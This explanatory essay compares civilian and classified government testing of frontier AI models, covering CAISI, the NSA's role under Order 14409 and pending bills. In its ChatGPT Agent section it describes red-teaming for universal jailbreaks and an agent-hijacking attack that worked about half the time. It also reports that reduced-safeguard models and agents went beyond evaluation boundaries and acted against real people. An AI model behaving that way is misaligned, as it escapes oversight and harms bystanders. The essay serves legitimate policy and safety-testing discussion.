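# Civilian or Classified: Who Should Test Frontier AI Models for Government

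## What a frontier AI testing body does and what classification changes

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, several governments have set up offices to test them for dangerous abilities, mainly the ability to help someone break into computer systems or make biological or chemical weapons. These evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers often have pre-deployment access, meaning they can use the model before its developer releases it.

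Governments have not settled on who should do this work. It can go to a civilian technical agency, to defence and intelligence bodies, or to a mixed or independent organisation. In the United States it began in a civilian centre and, within a few months of 2026, moved towards a classified process. The main American bodies in the dispute are these:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce.
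- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the civilian testing centre inside NIST. It has had three names so far.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, collects signals intelligence and protects national security computer systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure.
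- The Department of Energy, also civilian, oversees national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons.

All of them take part in TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a CAISI-led taskforce that had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

### One evaluation from start to finish

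In the summer of 2025, two government bodies, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and visit websites for a user. UK AISI is part of a civilian science and technology department. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the work in unusual detail.

Before testing began, OpenAI had signed voluntary agreements with CAISI and UK AISI. Such agreements have to settle which systems the testers may use, when they may use them, and who may see what they learn. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system was built, but began attacking the product in earnest only after its release in July. UK AISI started testing in May and continued through that release and the release of GPT-5 in August. Testing can therefore continue after launch even when testers have pre-deployment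 access.

The public version of a model refuses many requests, and filters catch others. A tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers therefore supply reduced-safeguard models, with the refusals and filters weakened or removed. UK AISI had "helpful-only" variants of this kind, along with unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. In the United States, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

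A model with reduced safeguards needs a secure place to run. OpenAI has reported incidents in which such models went beyond the intended boundaries of external cyber evaluations. In one British evaluation, AI agents with internet access acted against real people. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work only after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

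UK AISI and CAISI both red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, meaning they played the attacker, but they looked for different weaknesses. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods of getting round the safeguards for a whole range of harmful requests. CAISI looked for ways an outsider could take over the agent. It found two new security flaws, which it at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

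Tests of ability are more like exams. ExploitBench, for example, measures how often a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. CAISI and UK AISI ran it on the Chinese model Kimi K3, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model's success rate beside those of other models, with 95% confidence intervals. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI wrote in partnership with CAISI, covers knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale keeps models from seeing the questions before the test, since a model that has already seen them can score well without having the underlying ability. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through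 CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models also answered most of the questions they had recognised as possibly dangerous.

To tell whether a model that scores 67% on a test is dangerous, a tester has to compare that result with something else, such as other models' results (as with Kimi K3), what a novice could manage without help, or a threshold set in advance. Testers call the difference between what a novice can do with and without the model "uplift", and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring it. The threshold is the hardest comparison to get right, and outsiders can judge it only if they can see it. When CAISI widened its testing in May 2026, Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote in a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive that it would "need to define, and publish, what it's testing for". OpenAI's account of the 2025 work gives no pass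 mark. It reports that universal attacks became harder to develop, and that by the end anyone developing one had to use sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned them.

CAISI reported its attacks to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. UK AISI's team sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports and met with it about once a week. The team would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the team would try again. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing the product and to others by training its filters further.

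The last step, if it happens, is publication. In this case OpenAI, the company under test, published the account in September 2025, and it is full of praise for the partnership. The account is still informative, since few firms would volunteer that an attack on their product worked half the time, but OpenAI chose what to include. Findings also reach the public through system cards, the documents that developers issue with a new model to describe its testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on UK AISI's evaluations. In other cases governments publish the findings themselves, as they did with Kimi K3.

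### Four functions

An evaluation for government involves setting the standard, running the test, deciding how to respond to the result, and telling the public. One body could do all four, but rarely does. In the biological part of the ChatGPT Agent work, OpenAI's own policies defined what counted as misuse. A government team ran the attacks, which needed more outside skill than the other three functions. OpenAI then decided what to fix and when to release, and told the public.

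DualChem divides the work differently. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale wrote the questions and ran the models. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that government has to analyse the results and "ultimately make the policy decisions". Order 14409, the June 2026 executive order on models' cyber abilities, gives the director of the NSA the job of setting a classified threshold, but no developer needs a licence to release a model (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the testing framework it finalised in August.

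People arguing about who should "do the testing" can easily overlook that a reason to give an agency one function may not apply to the others. The NSA's experience of breaking into foreign computer networks is a good reason to let it help write the hardest cyber tasks, but it has little bearing on who should explain the results to hospitals and banks.

### What classification changes

Classification is a legal status that officials give to information. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 sets three levels, based on the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Except for nuclear weapons information, which has its own law, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. It ordinarily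 could not classify a developer's private test of its own model, but it could potentially do so if the tasks came from the NSA.

Staff at a testing body that does classified work need a security clearance. Getting one requires a background investigation that can take months, and normally only citizens are eligible, which rules out many machine learning researchers. Even cleared staff may see only the information they need for a particular duty, a rule known as "need to know", so two cleared testers in the same office may be unable to discuss their work with each other.

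Classification also means that staff handle the most sensitive material in specially approved rooms, without their phones, on computers cut off from the public internet. This complicates AI testing because frontier models usually run in the data centres of their developers or of cloud companies. A tester who typed a classified question over an ordinary connection would be sending it to one of those companies' servers. Testers therefore need either to run the model on approved computers or to get the developer's computers approved.

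Classification also restricts what anyone may say afterwards. Cleared staff must submit their writing for review before they publish, and disclosing classified material without permission can be a crime. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, exempts properly classified material. But Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment.

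If CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent had relied on a classified technique, the team would have needed approved computers to run it. OpenAI could have learned the details only through employees with clearances. It fixed the flaw in one business day, but that speed would have depended on whether one of those employees was an engineer who knew that part of the product. OpenAI's public account would have had to omit the technique. The test would still have been possible, and classified techniques may be the only way to test some threats realistically, but each step would have taken longer and involved fewer people.

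"Civilian" describes who is in charge, and a civilian body can do classified work, as the Department of Energy has for decades in its weapons laboratories. CAISI can too. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page under its latest name, gives it the task of leading "unclassified evaluations", but its May 2026 agreements also provide for tests in classified settings. It is unclear how often it uses those settings. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", whereas NIST's release said only that the agreements "support" such testing.

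Unclassified work is often not public either. Testers see trade secrets and unreleased products, and they find flaws that nobody should describe until the developer has fixed them. Agreements can require testers to keep all of this confidential, and FOIA has an exemption for confidential commercial information. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, but NIST's list of the centre's publications names only a handful of models. A company can waive confidentiality over its own information at any time, whereas only an authorised official can declassify classified information.

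### The civilian centre, 2023 to 2026

The Commerce Department announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute made its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. That December, the American and British institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 model before deployment, one of the early tests on UK AISI's public list.

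The Trump administration kept the institute but dropped "safety" from its name. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reported that Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Observers expected the institute to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI, but the testing continued. The work on ChatGPT Agent took place that summer, and CAISI later published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

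By the spring of 2026 the White House was reconsidering its hands-off approach. Cybersecurity Dive traces the change to Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude Mythos was too good at finding serious software flaws to release publicly. On 5 May NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in having agreements with CAISI. A spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. The agreements are voluntary and cover evaluation before and after release. Lutnick had also made CAISI the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems.

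The centre's director, Chris Fall, was new at the time. He had replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who had reportedly been forced out after four days. NIST later removed its press release about the agreements, according to an editor's note in Cybersecurity Dive.

The centre got its third name in autumn 2026. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains that President Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch. In October, FedScoop and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) both called the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and the centre's own page uses the same name. CAISI and CAISSI are the same office, and documents from June 2025 to September 2026 use the shorter form.

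## The case for a civilian testing agency

Americans who want civilians to test frontier models usually want CAISI to do it. Their case begins with the fact that CAISI is part of NIST, a measurement agency that does not build weapons or collect foreign secrets. If a tester finds that a model can break into a widely used operating system, an intelligence agency could warn the company that makes the system, or it could say nothing and use the flaw itself. NIST would only have a reason to warn the company.

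Supporters also expect companies to be more open with such an agency. CAISI cannot fine a developer or stop a release, so a developer risks less by handing over a model with its safeguards removed. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wrote in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* that CAISI's evaluations had "earned strong credibility with industry and government stakeholders". By August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Praise from companies is weak evidence, because they would have reason to like a tester with no power over them even if its tests were poor.

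Allies can also work more easily with a civilian centre. CAISI and UK AISI jointly published their assessment of Kimi K3, and two governments can agree on a public report much faster if neither has a classified technique to protect.

The scientific argument for civilian testing is that outside experts can check the tests for mistakes. In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, ask "who decides what counts as dangerous capability, and who can contest those decisions". They want testers to explain publicly how they build their benchmarks and to publish aggregate results, withholding only narrow details for security. They also think testers should state what each benchmark measures and how far its results carry over to real use. They give the example of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security.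 A model can answer its detailed questions about chemical ingredients without being able to work out a usable way of making the weapon. An outside chemist can point out that gap only if she knows what the test contains.

Order 14409 allows little of this kind of checking. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both helps to set the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. Liu wants NIST to publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to the most capable models. But a civilian agency would have the same weakness if it set and applied a standard without publishing its work. This part of the case depends on CAISI being free to publish, and in June 2026 the administration told it to stop publishing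 its model assessments.

### What the proposals would build

CAISI has no statute of its own, and several people have tried to write one or design a larger centre. The Federation's memo, from about mid-2025, proposes a version called CAISI+, which would stay in the Commerce Department and have separate directorates for evaluation, emergency response and research. The evaluators would look for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception and power-seeking.

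The emergency role is the unusual part of the proposal. By law, the director of CAISI+ would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for defence and foreign policy. The director could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency sessions of the NSC's Principals Committee. That committee consists largely of cabinet members, including the secretary of defence, so the head of what is now a small office in a standards agency would have the power to convene them.

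CAISI+ would also need its own secure computers. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could use to run it. Others involve sensitive information, for example about nuclear weapon design. The Federation wants a facility that has no connection to outside networks and can withstand hackers working for a hostile state. Without one, the Federation concedes, hosting weights would carry an unacceptable risk of theft. The facility need not be large. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced processors, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Less sensitive tests could run at the Energy Department's laboratories, which would also lend classified computers until the facility is ready.

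The Federation is more cautious about legal powers. It asks the White House to study whether the government needs new ones, such as guaranteed access to models or subpoenas like the ones the National Transportation Safety Board uses to investigate crashes. It hoped to have everything running by early 2027, which is now weeks away. In November, ABC News put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, the same as in mid-2025.

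The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a smaller proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the commerce secretary to keep a testing centre in NIST. The bill would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but keep its initials. The centre's agreements with developers would remain voluntary and could cover classified and unclassified evaluations of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its director would have to consult the secretaries of defence, energy and homeland security as well as the intelligence agencies, and could send assessments directly to the NSC.

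The bill would also require the director to publish, within 180 days, a definition of the "covered frontier systems" that the centre evaluates. Order 14409 uses nearly the same phrase, "covered frontier model", for a model that passes the NSA's classified threshold. If the bill passed and the order stayed in force, developers would face two similarly named categories, and only the bill's would have a public definition.

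The bill requires less openness than the case for a civilian agency would suggest. The director may publish evaluations but does not have to. Anything a developer gives the centre would be exempt from FOIA, and the centre could release it only with the developer's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. These protections should make companies more willing to cooperate, but they could also leave gaps in a critical report where the company refused consent.

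The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would turn CAISI into something closer to a regulator. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office says CAISI would license private auditors, who would report to it. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. Developers would also have to tell CAISI about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that developers would not have to carry out their auditors' recommendations.

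| | CAISI+ | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Commerce, growing out of the NIST centre | NIST | Commerce, outside NIST |
| Power over developers | None at first | None | Licenses the auditors that large developers must hire |
| Annual budget | $67–155 million, after set-up costs | $20 million, 2027–2032 | $100 million, 2027–2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers |
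| Reporting | Yearly to Congress, with a review by Congress's auditors after three years and a separate study of its scientific rigour | Yearly to two committees of Congress, on budget, goals, staffing gaps and new AI abilities | Developers and auditors report to CAISI; state attorneys general may ask for copies |

The sums for the two bills are authorisations. They set out what Congress may spend later, and do not themselves provide any money.

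The draft act would give CAISI more power but reduce some of the trust that supporters value. An engineer who knows that the testers also license the company's auditors and receive its incident reports may be more hesitant to tell them about a problem. The later *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps licensed auditors but gives the licensing and rule-making to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, so CAISI's testers would not have to do the licensing as well.

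Gupta and Reddie propose another division of the work. They would build on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot that has given academics access to computing power and data since 2024. They would add "NAIRR Secure", a set of computers cut off from outside networks where companies could place their models for testing without fear of leaks. NAIRR would provide the computers, and CAISI would design and govern the tests because NIST specializes in measurement.

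Gupta and Reddie would also test much more than frontier models. They think Washington fixates on the computing power behind a model and so overlooks small, specialised systems that can be just as useful in a war. One of their examples is Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset for training a model to pick out radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Under their plan, a chip maker that wanted an export licence for a new product would have to lend the product for testing, and companies with large private datasets meant for AI training would have to provide a sample. Academics and other trusted outsiders would build the most capable systems they could from these materials, and the testers would measure those systems.

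If tests showed that a cluster of mid-range chips could find software vulnerabilities automatically, the Commerce Department would have to revise its export thresholds immediately. No other proposal here ties a test result so closely to a government decision. The laboratory would also be risky to run, because the outsiders would be trying to build dangerous systems and the enclave would have to contain whatever they made.

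### Where the bills stand

Obernolte and four colleagues introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 June 2026. A week later the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to send it to the full House, the latest known step. Members added work to the bill on standards for AI agents, explaining how models reach their outputs, and tracking AI that does AI research.

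Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially paid technical experts. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money, but only "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". Transformer attributes the difficulty to a procedural rule that prevents bills from authorising more than the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was $20 million.

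The Senate has its own bill to write CAISI into law, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which two Democrats and two Republicans introduced in February. MeriTalk reported that an earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee on a voice vote in 2024, but its sponsors now have to start the process again.

The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft in July. It would override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, and Transformer reported that this provision went too far for most Democrats and had "all but killed its chances of moving this Congress". Its sponsors have been trying to pass it in pieces. One piece is the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors including Trahan, according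 to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Any of these bills that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Senator Budd's letter

One can support CAISI without opposing the NSA. On 30 June 2026, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials: Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. His letter followed reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The full text is in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

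Budd praises the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise and resources" and calls them critical for dealing with the security implications of leading models. He describes the classified process under Order 14409 but does not ask the president to withdraw or change it. He asks that CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and that the White House, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

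Budd's reasons are mostly about competition with China. American businesses could use CAISI's published findings on security flaws in DeepSeek's models to avoid unsafe products. A classified report could not have reached most of those businesses. Budd also argues that open findings help the private researchers and companies that build their own benchmarks, which adds to the country's ability to track AI.

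The letter comes from one senator and does not say who would decide what "to the extent possible" covers. The phrase could apply to nearly everything CAISI writes or almost none of it. Still, Budd, a Republican who admires the NSA and supports the administration's security aims, saw a loss in silencing the civilian centre. The House bill is similarly favourable to the agencies, since it requires the centre to consult defence and intelligence officials and allows it to run classified tests.

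### Threat knowledge and influence

The strongest objection to this case is that a small standards agency does not know enough about real attackers and that nobody important has to listen to it. NIST's scientists do not intercept foreign hackers' communications or break into foreign networks. On their own, they might write a careful test for an attack that serious adversaries gave up years ago. Transformer reported that some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department, partly because each has expertise that Commerce lacks.

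Critics who doubt CAISI's influence can point to 2026, when the administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models. CAISI's staff had apparently tested one of them days earlier, and its director had reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer found that their work seemed to have had little effect on the outcome, which came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

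CAISI's defenders argue, fairly convincingly, that a civilian agency can borrow the knowledge it lacks. The TRAINS taskforce already brings defence and intelligence staff into CAISI's work. The centre also has skills to offer in return. Transformer describes its technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But the House bill requires CAISI's director to consult the intelligence agencies without requiring them to share anything, so the arrangement would depend on goodwill.

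Supporters of a civilian agency usually respond to doubts about its influence by proposing to establish CAISI in law and fund it properly. They can cite UK AISI, which is also civilian and has no regulatory powers. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and appears to have more influence across government. It noted that recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Developers choose what goes into those documents, and CAISI's successful attack on ChatGPT Agent the year before shows that its staff can find serious flaws. But the British example suggests that CAISI's weakness owes more to its budget and its standing in government than to its being civilian.

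The money in the House bill would not close that gap. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". CAISI+ goes further by giving the director a right to be heard at the highest level, though a president could still ignore the advice.

Commerce's main mission, economic growth, is also a problem, because a test result that delays a profitable American product is awkward for the department. Gupta and Reddie supply some of the evidence, although they would keep testing at Commerce. In January 2025 the department issued a framework restricting exports of advanced chips and models. Within four months, under a new administration, it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and the harm to diplomacy. Gupta and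 Reddie complain that it did not engage with the weapons risks the rule was meant to reduce.

Some people think the centre would gain prominence, and perhaps funding, by moving closer to the president. This may already be happening. In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes.

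A statute might give CAISI some protection from this kind of pressure, as Transformer argues of the House bill. But under the bill, the commerce secretary would appoint the director with no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, so the law would not stop the White House from removing another director as quickly as it removed Collin Burns.

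## The case for testing led by defence and intelligence agencies

People in defence and intelligence agencies spend their careers studying weapons and the enemies who might use them. Supporters of putting these agencies in charge see testing frontier models as part of the same work. In their view, a model that can help someone shut down a power grid is a weapon, and the people who know most about how enemies would use it do classified work.

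*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an essay written for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, calls for governments to do more than test products. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is one of its four authors. A product tester tries to get round the safeguards of a model that a company plans to sell. Zelikow and colleagues want governments to do this and also to find out what a hostile state could build for itself with military, criminal or other data that no private company has.

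To find out, government testers would need models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". The authors compare this to vaccine research, where scientists have to handle dangerous pathogens, and sometimes develop them, in high-security laboratories. Testers who had built a harmful model would have a better idea of what defences to prepare. They could also tell intelligence agencies what signs a similar project abroad might give off.

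Companies are unlikely to do this themselves. It would probably not be profitable, and they lack the necessary classified information about enemies. They would also struggle to protect such a model from thieves. The essay cites researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, who think the highest level of security for AI systems is not feasible without significant government help.

Secret knowledge also improves tests of ordinary hacking. ExploitBench, the test that CAISI and UK AISI ran on Kimi K3, starts from known software vulnerabilities. Skilled foreign hackers can do more damage with flaws that nobody has patched, and an agency that breaks into networks itself has a better idea of what those attacks look like. It can also run tests that a standards agency cannot. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, citing The New York Times, reported in August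 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of American military networks and was evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* warns that attackers could use the details of a published hacking benchmark as "a roadmap for evaluating or improving their own systems". Gupta and Reddie propose publishing totals and withholding the sensitive details, which would deal with most of this problem. But a thief could still use the totals to identify which model is most worth stealing.

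Officials also argue that early access gives defenders time. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a conference in September that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop. If the government gets a model a month early, it can use it to look for flaws in software and get the makers to fix them before criminals have a model as good.

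A columnist in Semafor used a similar argument to defend keeping the government's testing framework private. The columnist thinks critics who want a public safety test overestimate the science. Nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, just as nobody in the 1920s knew how to make flying safe, so the government has no safety test to hide. In the columnist's view, the process is useful because it gives the government "a head start on what's coming", for attack as well as defence, and that advantage is worth keeping from rivals. But if the process cannot show whether a model is safe, hospitals and banks still need someone else to advise them.

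Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a model through a company's service, running it on government computers, or having it available for security tests of classified networks. Kosiba talked mostly about using models. An agency that works with models every day probably learns things that an outside tester would miss, though it also becomes a customer of the companies it tests.

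Zelikow and colleagues made a strong case for secret testing, but under civilian leadership. In 2024 officials in Washington and London preferred to keep their civilian institutes in the lead, and Zelikow and colleagues were "reluctant to second-guess these choices". They wanted allies to take part, and warned that national security habits and rules, such as American arms export regulations, were bound to get in the way. Frontier companies also employ people from many countries, who would have to believe that the work made more than one country safer.

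In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) also wanted the government to draw on the intelligence agencies' expertise without letting them "own model assessment entirely". One of his reasons was that companies also worry about chemical and biological weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality. Supporters of the present arrangement can reply that Order 14409, signed a few weeks after he wrote, gives the NSA a role only in measuring cyber abilities.

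### From Mythos to the signed order

After Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed the administration to respond. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) cites a Politico report that Bessent was worried about the financial system and critical infrastructure and thought Cairncross was moving too slowly.

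By May, officials were fighting over who would test the next model like it. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described three camps: the Commerce Department, which already had CAISI and its agreements with developers; national security officials, who wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models before release; and a group of aides who sided with the industry.

Cairncross proposed a new testing centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. His own office, with about 85 employees, could hardly have done the testing. Uren, citing The Washington Post, writes that sources called the conflict between the Commerce Department and the national security aides a "knife fight". The Post also attributed the removal of the web page announcing CAISI's new agreements to "sensitivity" from the White House.

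President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had talked him out of it. Sacks warned that the order might slow American companies in their race with China. He also argued that a larger scheme was unnecessary because the companies were already cooperating with the government, partly through voluntary agreements that let CAISI test their models.

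Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared it with the May draft and found two notable differences:

- The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. The signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14.
- The draft told the lead agencies to consult the director of NIST. The signed order tells them to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST.

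The shorter period could limit what testers find. UK AISI had about two months with ChatGPT Agent before its release. Apart from the shorter period, Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Trump had signed "practically the same document".

It is not entirely clear who won. The Wall Street Journal called the order a win for both Bessent and Cairncross, according to Gizmodo, but Frazier describes reports that Cairncross had opposed a more aggressive response. Both accounts could be right if Cairncross wanted security agencies to do the testing but was in less of a hurry than Bessent. The Journal also reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

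### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified way of measuring cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The White House's published text names three lead officials and three others they must consult. Most of them act through someone else, usually the head of an agency. The text does not mention CAISI by name.

| Official | Role in creating the benchmark and framework | Role in "such a determination" |
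|---|---|---|
| Defence secretary, through the director of the NSA | Leads | The NSA director decides |
| Homeland security secretary, through the director of CISA | Leads | The CISA director is consulted |
| Treasury secretary | Leads | Not named |
| White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director | Consulted | The national cyber director is consulted |
| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
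| Commerce secretary, through the director of NIST | Consulted | Not named |

The agencies have to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so they can presumably make it harder as models improve. They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

They must also "determine the threshold" that makes a model a covered frontier model. The next sentence begins "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", and commentators have interpreted it differently. Defense One took it to mean that the director decides which models meet the threshold. In the paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects on the assumption that the director also sets the threshold. BGR wrote that the director "gets the final determination", which could mean either.

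On the most natural reading, which is narrower than Liu's, the director probably decides only the threshold, since that is the only determination the previous sentence calls for. A later clause lets developers "engage the Federal Government to determine whether" a model qualifies, without naming an agency. If this reading is right, a different agency could apply the threshold to each model, which would answer part of Liu's objection. In practice, the NSA will probably both set and apply the threshold, since it knows the classified benchmark best.

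Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model they are developing qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for their trade secrets and against insider leaks. They can also help choose the trusted partners that get the model early to help them strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. A power company could therefore use a model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before attackers had the model. But section 3 does not set out what the government should do if a model does alarmingly well on the tests.

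Section 2 of the order assigns some of the follow-up to CISA and the Treasury. CISA must help agencies, state and local authorities, and infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. In August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, cited the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, as an example of how the order was working, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026).

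Collecting all this information in one place creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could become targets. It also notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

Under its final clause, section 3 cannot be read to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Cairncross has defended this approach, saying a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished. But the limit applies only to section 3, and the administration has other powers. The Congressional Research Service noted that by early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Defense One reported that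 parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export control dispute with the company.

Some observers think the result is close to licensing anyway. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

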